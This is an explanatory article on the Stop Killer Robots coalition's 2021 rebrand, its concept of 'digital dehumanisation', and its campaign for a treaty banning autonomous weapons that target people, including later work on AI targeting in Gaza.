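# Stop Killer Robots' 2021 rebrand and its turn to "digital dehumanisation"

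## The coalition before 2021 and what the rebrand changed

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It formed in October 2012 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and took its shorter name in October 2021 along with a new logo, website and video. In its early years the coalition argued mainly about whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian on the battlefield, and who would be responsible for its mistakes. In November 2020, about a year before the rebrand, it began to present autonomous weapons as the extreme case of "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. A treaty remained its main goal after the change.

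### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and strike targets without further human approval. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the process. A person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors take readings from the surroundings, and it strikes when those readings fit a "target profile", a general pattern of data such as heat, shape, weight or movement. That person has not chosen the specific target and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will fall. The operator of a remotely controlled armed drone, by contrast, picks each target.

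States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the convention has a general framework and five protocols so far, and its members can add more for new kinds of weapon. In 1995 they adopted Protocol IV, which outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had used them. Human Rights Watch, which had worked for that protocol, later asked for autonomous weapons to be outlawed before anyone used them too.

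The convention had 128 member states in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. They decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the review conference of November 2026 failed to launch treaty negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report.

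### The founding and the demand for a ban

Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, recalled how the coalition began. Mary Wareham worked for the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which in October 2012 invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They met in New York on 19 October. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* names the seven organisations that agreed to found the coalition:

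- Human Rights Watch
- Article 36, a British group that works to reduce harm from weapons
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists
- IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation (now PAX)
- Mines Action Canada
- the Nobel Women's Initiative
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs

Two more organisations, one from Japan and one from the international women's peace movement, soon joined them on the steering committee. Several of the founders had already helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Wareham, the coordinator, came from Human Rights Watch, which in November 2012 had published *Losing Humanity*, the first detailed NGO report on fully autonomous weapons.

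The coalition then launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using such weapons, through a treaty and national laws. "Pre-emptive" meant acting before the weapons existed, and Human Rights Watch (2013) described them as "potential future weapons".

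The coalition gave four main reasons for the demand. Machines would lack the judgement to separate soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack was proportionate. After a wrongful killing, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer was legally responsible. One country's deployment would push others into an arms race. The coalition also argued that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, objected that letting machines make life-and-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line".

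The moral argument was there from the first day, but the 2013 statement did not connect weapons with the automated decisions that people face in civilian life. Its examples came from war, with no mention of policing or border control.

Wareham remembered that media pundits "instantly derided" the coalition's name and called its goal unrealistic. Diplomats took the goal more seriously. In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, a decision that any single state could have blocked.

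The demand barely changed over the following years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told a CCW meeting in April 2018 that it sought to keep "meaningful human control" over force by banning fully autonomous weapons. The coalition uses this phrase to mean that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *About us* page from around the start of 2020 and Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020), from August of that year, have the same wording.

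### The vision statement of November 2020

Three months after that toolkit, the coalition adopted a new account of what it was for. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our Vision and Values* begins with weapons that use computing and sensors to pick out targets, and moves at once to the influence of "computer processing and algorithmic thinking" on everybody's lives. Five goals follow. The coalition seeks:

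- to build social norms against autonomous killing "in warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances"
- to demand meaningful human control in any use of force
- "to counter digital dehumanisation" and protect human rights
- to build recognition that people share responsibility for the technologies that shape their dealings with one another
- to challenge inequalities that technology reproduces or makes worse

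The phrase "digital dehumanisation" occurs once in the document, without a definition. The treaty, the document's only concrete legal measure, comes after the list of goals, in a separate sentence that begins "In furtherance of these goals". It would prohibit machines that determine whom to kill and require meaningful human control over the use of force. Formally, this made the treaty a means to a wider social end, whereas in 2013 the ban had been the campaign's whole purpose.

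Human Rights Watch was still coordinating the coalition at this point, and its coordinator was already using the new language. Wareham (2020), in *Statement by Campaign Coordinator Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch*, dated 2 November, opened with the same sentence as the vision statement. She too urged people to value each other "not through calculation but through understanding". She did not use the term digital dehumanisation, and she closed by asking states to launch treaty negotiations in 2021. The new message was therefore in use four months before the leadership changed. Article 36, which took over, had been on the steering committee all along and may have helped draft the message.

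Staff began using the term "digital dehumanisation" in the first half of 2021, before the rebrand. In *Digital Dehumanisation*, Isabelle Jones, the coalition's outreach manager, placed autonomous weapons at "the far end of a spectrum of increasing automation" that also includes facial recognition and predictive policing. On 24 March, staff presented the vision statement to members at a global meeting of more than 180 campaigners. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021), an account of the meeting, describes the statement as signalling "an evolution" in how the coalition framed its thinking. In June, four months before it took its new name, the coalition held a session called "Preventing Digital Dehumanisation" at RightsCon, an annual conference on technology and human rights, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* (2021) page.

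### A new coordinator in March 2021

The global meeting was also Wareham's farewell. She had coordinated the coalition since its founding, and she published personal reasons for leaving, saying that the pandemic had hastened her long-planned return from the United States to New Zealand. She kept her job at Human Rights Watch, which kept its seat on the steering committee. Nothing in her account suggests a disagreement over the message.

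Article 36 took over the coordination from a fellow founder, with its managing director, Richard Moyes, in charge. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* describes the group as the first NGO to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and as the organiser of the 2013 launch events. Moyes was one of the coalition's spokespeople at the time.

The style of leadership did change. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020*, which runs to March 2021, describes the coalition as becoming a "one voice, many faces" campaign. More of the direct leadership passed to three staff managers: Jones for outreach, Ousman Noor for relations with governments and Clare Conboy for media. Jones and Conboy had both worked for the coalition since 2018.

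The coalition was not a registered body at the time, so other organisations held its money. Mines Action Canada was its fiscal and legal sponsor and oversaw most of the funds, while Human Rights Watch sponsored its programme for charitable giving. The annual reports for 2020 and 2021 both describe this arrangement but don't say when it began. Jones was already working from Mines Action Canada's Ottawa office around the start of 2020, which suggests that the group supported the coalition before the change of coordinator.

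### The launch of October 2021

The visible rebrand came in October 2021, seven months after the handover. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* records the launch of "our new branding, website and brand video". The stated purpose was to present automated harm, digital dehumanisation and autonomy in weapons as "accessible issues" that would attract public, political and media interest. Automated harm is the coalition's term for the damage done when automated decisions go against a person. The timing suited the coalition's diplomacy, since a CCW review conference was due that December.

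According to *Stop Killer Robots*, a case study by Fat Beehive, the agency that did the design work, the coalition wanted to modernise its brand and appeal to "Gen Z and millennials". The agency called the old look "dated", with a "dystopian feel" aimed solely at young men such as gamers. It studied brands popular with younger people, including the second-hand clothes marketplace Depop and the oat drink maker Oatly. It tried out images of surveillance states and digital glitches alongside warmer photographs of people, and it devised a "human" voice and a "robot" voice, each with its own typeface. The website's imagined visitors included a young activist with progressive interests and a technology worker looking for campaigns on the ethical use of AI. The new logo is a round full stop that alludes to the peace symbol.

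The agency is advertising its own work here, and it gives no figures on who followed the coalition before or after the rebrand. Its description of the old audience may fit the graphics, but it does not fit the coalition's activities. The coalition was courting young people of both sexes well before the rebrand. In 2020 alone, it set up a youth network and helped convene a global youth conference, and a member organisation built partnerships with Scout groups in six Latin American countries. The coalition also won a Belgian peace prize for which nine in ten voters were aged 18 or under.

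### The two mission statements

The mission statement that opens the annual report grew from one sentence in 2020, before the launch, to three in 2021, after it.

| Element | 2020 report | 2021 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Established in 2013" | "We didn't expect a campaign to Stop Killer Robots to be needed" | Date dropped; line added from the vision statement |
| Name | "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" | "the Stop Killer Robots coalition" | Shortened |
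| Kind of body | "a global coalition of member organizations" | "coalition" | "Coalition" kept; "global" and "member organizations" dropped |
| Setting | none | "With growing digital dehumanisation" | Added |
| General aim | none | "to ensure human control in the use of force" | Added to the mission, though the aim was an old one |
| Legal demand | "new international law on autonomy in weapons systems" | "an international legal treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons systems" of two kinds | Kept and made more specific |
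| Ending | none | "rules to protect our humanity" | Added |

The two kinds of weapon in the 2021 text are those that "would target humans" and those that would operate without meaningful human control. The revision made the demand for law longer and more exact. It also added digital dehumanisation to the mission, but only in a short opening phrase about the state of the world. The phrase moved there from the third of the goals listed directly below the mission in the 2020 annual report.

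Stop Killer Robots also kept its older call for "new international law on autonomy in weapons systems", which is still on the home page of its new website, *Less autonomy. More humanity*.

The coalition made one change to its demand before it wrote either mission statement. In 2013 it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but neither statement includes that formula, because by then the coalition wanted a treaty that combined prohibitions with rules for other systems. It has since revised its mission again, and its *Annual Report 2025* includes the new statement.

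### "Campaign" after the name change

The old name stayed in use after the rebrand. The coalition's 2021 annual report referred to "our campaign" throughout and used "The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" in full in its governance section. Allies also used the old name. When Amnesty International UK publicised a social media filter that it had launched with the coalition in October 2021, it named Noor's employer as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) signed a letter to the British government, dated 3 December 2021, on behalf of the steering committee of the "UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

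Five years after the rebrand, Stop Killer Robots still uses its old name in places. Its *About Us* page, as it stood in October 2026, has both "The Stop Killer Robots campaign" and the full old name, and the website menu above *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, from November 2026, offers an explanation of what "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots stands for". The media page gives October 2021 as the date the coalition formed, evidently a mistake for October 2012, which could mislead readers about the relaunch.

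The coalition's reason for dropping "Campaign to" from its name is unclear. It gave none in its annual report for 2021, and the agency gave none in its case study, which covers the logo, colours and typefaces in some detail. The coalition had used the short form as its web address since 2013, and Amnesty had put it in the title of the 2020 toolkit. The coalition may also have liked that the short form reads as a command, which suits a logo shaped like a full stop, but that is a guess from the design. It kept the words "killer robots", which pundits had mocked in 2012.

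## The coalition's case for the new message

The coalition gave fuller reasons for its new message than for its new name. Its staff and members argued that software already harms people by treating them as data. They said a weapon that picks out human targets does the same, with the worst possible result, so a treaty should ban such weapons outright.

### What digital dehumanisation means

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a short explainer by the coalition's research manager, Catherine Connolly, gives the fullest definition. Connolly argues that reducing people to data for decisions that "negatively affect their lives" deprives them of dignity, demeans their humanity, and removes or replaces human involvement or responsibility. Jones had used almost the same words in early 2021 to describe the effects of killer robots, and Connolly applied them to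 automated decisions in general.

Connolly conceded that digitising information about people and using it for automated decisions "is not always problematic", though she wrote that it makes dehumanisation and automated harm more likely. By her definition, software that correctly pays a pension every month is not digital dehumanisation, because it leaves nobody worse off. Stop Killer Robots is less careful on its website. In *Emerging tech and AI*, it concedes only that technology "can be amazing" before calling autonomous weapons the "ultimate form" of digital dehumanisation.

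If automated decisions are sometimes harmless, the coalition needs a further reason to rule them out in weapons, and Connolly gave two. First, weapons injure or kill people, which is more severe than the unfair exam grades, refused loans and wrongful arrests that other automated decisions can lead to. Second, using force requires judging a complicated scene and doubting one's first impression, and she argued that machines can do neither.

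### Nolan's argument about software and responsibility

Connolly's definition leaves open how software dehumanises people. Laura Nolan offered an explanation in *No Dehumanising Tech*. Nolan is a programmer who resigned from Google over Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. She belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the coalition's founders.

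Nolan began with ordinary bureaucracy, such as a welfare office, where software now runs most of the work and distances staff from the people whose cases they handle. She took this point from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* that officials far from the final result may give orders without knowing what the orders do. Programmers are usually even further away, and Nolan wrote that they often build rigid systems to replace offices where a clerk could make an exception. One of her examples is Ibrahim Diallo, whose employer's personnel software in effect fired him by repeatedly marking him as no longer employed.

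Distance makes it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility. Employers judge programmers on whether the code works, runs fast and has the requested features. Managers work far from the counter where someone loses a benefit. Front-line staff have to work within the system, and it is easiest for them to follow the software's recommendation. They can all do their jobs well without anyone asking whether the outcome is right.

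Nolan's best evidence comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise officers on whether to detain an immigrant. In 2017 the agency altered the tool to recommend detention for every undocumented immigrant, and detentions "skyrocketed". Nolan gave no figures, and the US government was also tightening immigration enforcement that year, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. The case still supports her point about responsibility, because officers could override the recommendation but few did.

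Nolan also cited European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". She observed that people outside wealthy Western countries often have less protection. Even the European rule might not have helped the immigrants, because an officer formally made each decision.

Nolan concluded that the "only logical end" of digital dehumanisation is to automate the decision to kill. An army is a bureaucracy, and she thought that all bureaucracies care only about efficiency and technical success. This is the weakest step in her argument. Her examples show that people defer to software and lose sight of those it affects, which is a good reason to fear automated killing, but they don't show that a country that automates its welfare offices will go on to automate its weapons. The claim is easier to defend if "end" means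 the far end of a scale, as Jones and Connolly presented it.

### How a weapon matches a person to a target profile

The comparison with civilian software depends on how an autonomous weapon finds its target. Richard Moyes described the mechanism in *Target profiles*, a paper that Article 36 published in August 2019, before he became the coalition's coordinator. He distinguished weapons aimed at a "where and when" from weapons aimed at a "what". A soldier who fires an artillery shell chooses the place and the time, while one who lays a mine chooses only a type of target. The mine explodes wherever and whenever its sensor detects a target of that type, without anyone looking at the sensor data first.

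Moyes used the landmine to explain target profiles. A common anti-personnel mine has a pressure plate as its sensor, and its profile might be "weight greater than 10kg". The army that laid it wants to hit enemy soldiers, but civilians, large animals and vehicles also weigh more than 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way with a higher threshold, 150 kilograms in his illustration. The profile is always a rough substitute for the target the user has in mind.

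Better sensors allow narrower profiles, but they don't remove the problem. A weapon triggered by the heat of any vehicle engine will strike a civilian lorry as readily as an armoured vehicle, so a commander needs to know what else fits the profile. That may be impossible if machine learning produced the profile, because nobody may be able to tell which features trigger the weapon. Profiling people is even harder, because it is illegal to attack soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, yet their weight and body heat may hardly change.

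The table compares such a weapon with two of the civilian systems in Connolly's explainer.

| | Benefits algorithm | Facial-recognition arrest | Weapon that targets people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that goes in | Records about the claimant, such as income and employment | Measurements of a face, such as the distance between the eyes | Sensor readings, such as heat, weight or movement |
| What decides | Software applies rules or a risk score to the claim | Software matches the face to a stored image, and police act on the match | Software compares the readings with a target profile and triggers the strike |
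| Who can intervene | Staff can correct the decision, and the claimant can appeal | An officer can check the match, and a court can release the suspect | The user can limit the area and duration and perhaps switch the weapon off, but nobody approves the individual strike |
| Harm | Lost income or a false accusation of fraud | Wrongful arrest and imprisonment | Injury or death |

In each case, software compares data about a person with a pattern that other people chose or trained it to find. The cases differ most in whether someone can intervene. One case Stop Killer Robots cited was a Swedish system that stopped welfare payments for up to 70,000 unemployed people. A government can pay that money back, although late and after real hardship. A police officer can look at a suspect and see that the match is wrong. With the weapon, nobody can notice the mistake before the strike or undo a death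 afterwards.

The comparison with facial recognition is looser than Connolly made it sound. She wrote that weapons use data "in the same way" as the police do, but the police are usually looking for one particular person, whereas a simple target profile fits anybody with the right heat or weight. A weapon with such a profile can kill someone nobody meant to attack even when it works exactly as designed, without any technical error like a false facial match.

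### Why the coalition adopted the message

Conboy, the media manager, explained the new message to members at the global meeting in March 2021. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, she called the effort to stop killer robots "part of a broader societal and technological moment". She said the wish to build such weapons "isn't separate from the desire to automate what shouldn't be automated". Jones had made much the same point. She objected that companies and governments present technology as a quick solution to social problems and ignore biased data and the loss of human understanding.

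Conboy gave much of the credit for this thinking to the work of campaigners, especially campaigners of colour, over the previous year. In May 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set up a working group on intersectionality, the study of how racism, sexism and other kinds of discrimination combine. In June it published a statement supporting the Black Lives Matter protesters, which admitted that the coalition and other civil society groups had failed to address systemic racism. *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), by the Buddhist organisation SGI, describes the working group's main aim as improving diversity within the coalition and helping it take an intersectional approach. SGI and the coalition also co-hosted a forum on race and disarmament that October, which drew 115 people from 40 countries.

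Research on racial bias gave the coalition a concrete link between civilian software and weapons. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of SGI explained the link in Stop Killer Robots' chapter *Intersectionality and Racism* (2021). She cited a study by Joy Buolamwini in which facial recognition software had an error rate of 34.4% for dark-skinned women. She also cited the London police's database of suspected gang members, in which 78% of almost 4,000 people were black, although by the police's own figures black people made up 27% of those responsible for violent offences. Ramsay-Jones argued that weapons built on biased AI would put the same groups in more danger than others. Her figures come from civilian systems and are most relevant to weapons that would recognise faces or behaviour, and less relevant to weapons that react to weight or heat.

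The lawyer Thompson Chengeta told the March 2021 meeting that automation could also hide racism. He asked whether people would still be talking about race if a machine had killed George Floyd, the black American whose murder by a police officer set off the 2020 protests. He thought they probably would not, even though race would still have played a part.

The coalition also wanted new allies. At its first RightsCon, in July 2020, it held a panel on how personal data could feed autonomous weapons, and its campaigners met activists who worked on surveillance, facial recognition and algorithmic bias. The coalition's annual report for 2021 lists human rights, technology, interfaith, military and youth groups among its outreach targets. Alena Popova, who had campaigned in Russia for a ban on facial recognition, told the March meeting that many signatories of her petition were young. She called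 young people the "major audience" for a campaign against targeting people with algorithms. Nolan asked her fellow programmers, many of whom had taken up the slogan "No tech for ICE" in 2019, to widen it to "No dehumanising tech".

In 2020 the CCW held only one week of talks on autonomous weapons, in September, when countries including France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called a new treaty "premature". The convention then postponed its November meeting because of the pandemic, and Wareham regretted that it could not meet online. Jones wrote that progress had stopped, partly for lack of political will, and that the coalition would use 2021 to broaden its community and find new partners. She did not say that the stalled talks had caused the change of message. Still, it was a sensible time to look for support outside Geneva, and an issue that affected people's daily lives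 was easier to explain to newcomers than the law of armed conflict.

The coalition returned to RightsCon on 10 June 2021 with its panel "Preventing Digital Dehumanisation", which Jones moderated for an audience of more than 85. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published an account of the session, which opened with Nolan's idea that people who rely on software to judge others come to treat a person as an object to act upon. Mutale Nkonde, who runs AI for the People, described biased training data as "old racism using new machines".

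Two panellists discussed targeting. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected that a machine cannot learn to tell civilians from combatants the way it learns to tell apples from oranges, because people have varied identities and relationships. The result, she said, is "very crude stereotyping" that the machine's makers then present as precision. Sarah Shoker, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, cited the military category "military-aged males", under which boys as young as 15 can be classed as combatants.

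The panel mostly proposed measures for civilian technology: audits, human rights impact assessments and better regulation of data. A weapons treaty would deliver none of these. The session suited an audience of digital-rights activists, but it also suggests that the new message could lead well beyond the coalition's demand for a treaty.

### From the message to a treaty

The coalition wanted a treaty with three parts:

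- a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to target people
- a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control
- rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control

The digital dehumanisation argument mainly supports the ban on anti-personnel weapons. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing from the coalition's research team, Automated Decision Research, argues that states should prohibit such weapons because they cannot work without reducing people to data. This gave the coalition an answer to a common reply to its older arguments, which was that better machines might not confuse civilians with soldiers. The objection to processing people as objects holds however accurate the machines are, and it applies to soldiers as well as civilians.

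Article 36 had drawn this distinction by November 2019. *Targeting people*, a policy note Maya Brehm wrote for the organisation, separated "targeting the wrong people" from "targeting people wrongly". An army might avoid hitting the wrong people by clearing civilians from an area, but Brehm warned that anyone left inside might then have to prove they were not a target. "Targeting people wrongly" is about how the weapon comes to strike someone. No human being considers that person at the time, and afterwards there may be nobody who can give a reason for the attack.

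Brehm also found precedents for a ban based on whether a weapon targets people. States had already prohibited exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and they treated anti-personnel mines differently from other landmines. She thought the treaty also needed rules for weapons that target objects, because a weapon aimed at a vehicle or a building can kill the people inside and raises many of the same problems of control.

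The three-part structure is older than the new message. In his August 2019 paper for Article 36, fifteen months before the vision statement, Moyes proposed prohibiting systems that target people, systems whose target profiles users cannot understand, and systems that can change their own profiles. For all other systems, he proposed duties on the user, including limits on the time and area of operation. He also warned that reducing people to "data points" risked a "further dehumanisation of conflict". The legal demand and the later message thus grew out of the same concern, and Article 36 had written about both before it took over the coalition.

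The coalition was developing its own proposal at the time. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (November 2019) called for a treaty to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. At an online forum hosted by Germany in April 2020, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch presented the coalition's plan as a mixture of prohibitions and obligations. Wareham named both bans in her November 2020 statement, and Jones soon described the ban on targeting people as one of "three pillars". The coalition had settled its position by the time of the rebrand. Its guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (November 2021), asked governments to support both bans along with regulation.

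In the Article 36 podcast *Machines not targeting people*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) gave practical as well as moral reasons for banning machines that target people. Few armies used such weapons, apart from landmines, so states would lose little by giving them up. The makers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, had built it to fire without human approval, but their customers asked for a person to approve each shot. Moyes thought that a simple rule would also put pressure on countries that refused to join the treaty. He conceded that existing law does not straightforwardly require the ban, and he based the case on morality and precaution.

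Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at Article 36, argued that a rule against "algorithmic killing" was the least that states should agree on, and that it could influence how they treat automated decisions in policing, employment and credit. She acknowledged that the proposed treaty would not cover decision-support systems, which suggest targets to a human. These systems became a major issue in Gaza two years later.

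Moyes took the argument to the CCW on 1 October 2021, the month of the rebrand. In his *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons* (Moyes, 2021), he told diplomats that machines that target people directly are "blind to human dignity". He pointed out that other areas of society had already accepted limits on automated decisions that harm people, and complained that the chair's draft did not mention a ban on targeting people.

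By then the coalition had an influential ally in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which on 12 May 2021 recommended a treaty with almost the same structure. The ICRC wanted to rule out autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target human beings, and to regulate the rest. Its proposed limits included restricting such weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed both the structure and the call for new law. Defense One (2021) quoted Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, who expected many states to take their cues from the ICRC. He described its position as nuanced and said it drew on the views of both campaigners and the US government.

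The two proposals differ a little on control. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The coalition's test is meaningful human control, which Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* applies to weapons whose user cannot limit where or for how long they operate, even if their behaviour is otherwise easy to predict.

The coalition and the ICRC differ more in their reasons. The ICRC justified its ban on targeting people by "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and by the need to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. It did not mention welfare software or predictive policing. A government can therefore support the ban without accepting the coalition's wider account of digital dehumanisation, and the ban may be easier to win on the ICRC's narrower grounds. The ICRC (2026) again called for a treaty that would prohibit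 some autonomous weapons and limit all others.

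## How allies used the idea and how the coalition extended it

Several of the coalition's members adopted the phrase "digital dehumanisation", and from late 2022 the coalition ran a public campaign under that name. Governments and the Red Cross mostly kept using older terms such as "human control". In 2025 the coalition widened its mandate to include software that suggests targets to soldiers, citing the war in Gaza as its main example.

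### Members that adopted the phrase

Amnesty International used the phrase "digital dehumanisation" within weeks of the rebrand. On 2 November 2021 Amnesty and the coalition released "Escape the Scan", a filter for Instagram and Facebook, although the coalition's annual report puts the launch in October. According to Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, the filter imitated features of weapons then in development, such as facial recognition, movement sensors and the ability to attack without meaningful human control. Visitors to a shopping centre in east London could try a larger version for two weeks. Verity Coyle, an Amnesty adviser on military and policing, warned that autonomous weapons would "intensify the digital dehumanisation of society".

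A petition released with the filter asked governments to support treaty negotiations, and the coalition counted 17,000 signatures in four weeks. Amnesty International (2021) also argued that recognition technologies do immense harm to human rights even when they "work", which is similar to the coalition's own objection to weapons that target people.

Human Rights Watch used the phrase in a headline in March 2023. *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* was a short account of the coalition's first face-to-face global conference since the pandemic, held in Costa Rica. Digital dehumanisation was a central theme, and the 68 campaigners from 29 countries discussed how automated systems could worsen existing imbalances of power.

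Human Rights Watch used the term more narrowly in 2025 than it had two years earlier. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls for a treaty that avoids digital dehumanisation and attributes the danger to target profiles. It uses the term for what a weapon does to its target, and hardly at all for welfare software.

The report assesses autonomous weapons against six human rights obligations and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. Human Rights Watch had covered life, dignity and remedy in 2014. Peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy were additions that match the coalition's newer concerns with policing, biased data and surveillance. The privacy argument applies even before a weapon is fired, because developers of an AI-based system would probably need mass surveillance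 to train and test it. Neither this argument nor Ramsay-Jones's argument about bias applies much to weapons that react to weight or heat.

SGI supplied the presenter, Ramsay-Jones, for the coalition's own Digital Dehumanisation campaign. She was to host all six planned videos, according to SGI (2023). SGI dates the launch to 7 December 2022, while the coalition dates it to November. Her first guests were Connolly, a street artist whose comic strip was about the loss of privacy at home, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

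SGI also quoted a looser definition, under which digital dehumanisation covers automated decisions that "affect our lives". Connolly had written "negatively affect". Without "negatively", the definition would include harmless decisions too. Human Rights Watch kept the word in 2023, and so did the coalition when it wrote to the UN in 2025.

### Allies that kept their own terms

The coalition reached the digital-rights groups it had courted at RightsCon. Guariglia wrote an article for the coalition about robots and "digital surveillance", a more familiar term in his field than "digital dehumanisation". A lawyer from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wrote with Connolly about European AI rules and military technology. Privacy International joined a panel that the coalition and Austria held at the UN in October 2025. These groups clearly shared some of the coalition's concerns, but appearing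 on its platforms doesn't mean they adopted its vocabulary.

TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights organisation and coalition member, is a clearer example of a group adopting the idea. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* lists TEDIC's event on digital dehumanisation and killer robots among the highlights of the coalition's small-grants programme.

The Red Cross and the coalition both use an older phrase, "meaningful human control". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during that November's review conference, urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". In 2023 the ICRC's president and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, jointly asked states to agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions by 2026, citing the need to protect present and future generations.

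Latin American and Caribbean governments came closer to the new message. More than 30 of them endorsed the Belén Communiqué in February 2023, after a regional conference in Costa Rica. Human Rights Watch quoted the communiqué's call for human control "to prevent further dehumanization of warfare". That wording concerns war and doesn't mention automated decisions in civilian life. Caribbean governments adopted their own declaration that September, at a conference supported by the coalition and SGI. The coalition quoted a passage from it on meaningful human control.

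### From a publicity theme to a wider mandate

For two years the new message changed the coalition's publicity more than its formal purpose. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* and *Annual Report 2023* repeat the 2021 mission statement, which includes digital dehumanisation as part of the background. The Digital Dehumanisation campaign used human stories and outside experts to make autonomous weapons easier for the public to understand. In 2023 it included an interview with Amnesty's technology team about facial recognition in New York, Mumbai and the occupied Palestinian territories. A travelling exhibition, "Automated by Design", opened in New York that October, during the UN General Assembly.

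Stop Killer Robots judged that the campaign had succeeded in "changing the landscape" of conversations about killer robots, but gave no measurement of this. It did have figures for *Immoral Code*, a short documentary released in May 2022, six months before the campaign began. The film had more than 150,000 views on YouTube and screenings in over 20 countries.

The coalition then rewrote its mission, publishing the new text in its report for the year to March 2025. Its aims now included countering digital dehumanisation, alongside meaningful human control and less automated harm. A treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons still came first. The new text no longer singled out weapons that target humans, although in Geneva the coalition kept demanding a ban on them. Stop Killer Robots called this mission "new" in its 2025 report, but the only change from the previous year was the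 removal of the opening line about not having expected to need a campaign.

Widening the mandate was a bigger step. Nicole van Rooijen became executive director in January 2025, and that year the coalition left the care of Mines Action Canada and began operating as an independent Swiss association in Geneva. In her message for the 2025 report, van Rooijen wrote that the coalition had begun with autonomous weapons alone but would now also work on AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors". She said the primary objective was still a treaty on autonomous weapons, and that the added work could build pressure for it.

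Van Rooijen called one part of this work "the pipeline of harm", which starts when a company or government collects personal data without informed consent. The data is then misused to control people and fed into algorithms that can pick out individuals as targets, and the pipeline ends with an autonomous weapon.

The pipeline claim is stronger than the one Jones made in 2021, when she placed facial recognition and autonomous weapons on a single spectrum, because it requires each stage to supply the next, not just resemble it. To prove it, the coalition would have to show that data from civilian life reached a targeting system. The idea also gives campaigners more places to intervene, including data protection law and the companies that hold the data.

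The coalition has already approached investors. In 2025 it launched a statement with the Italian fund manager Etica Funds that invites them to support a treaty. Van Rooijen also wrote that the coalition does not want to become the expert on every stage of the pipeline, and hopes instead to connect people who work on civilian AI with those who work on security.

### Gaza and software that suggests targets

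Stop Killer Robots had made its case about Gaza in 2025, in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The secretary-general was collecting views for a report on military AI that would focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and the coalition argued that the two subjects belong together.

The coalition's main example was the Israeli army's decision-support systems, which recommend people as targets. According to reports the coalition cited, the army approved huge numbers of these recommendations quickly and with minimal checking. The coalition called this digital dehumanisation. It also blamed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, and argued that the practice had contributed directly to "massive and devastating harm to civilians".

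Stop Killer Robots connected the software to autonomous weapons in two ways. First, an army could link a target list to a weapon that strikes whatever is on the list, which would make the decision-support system part of an autonomous one. Second, if human approval is only nominal, a strike on a suggested target is already close to an autonomous one.

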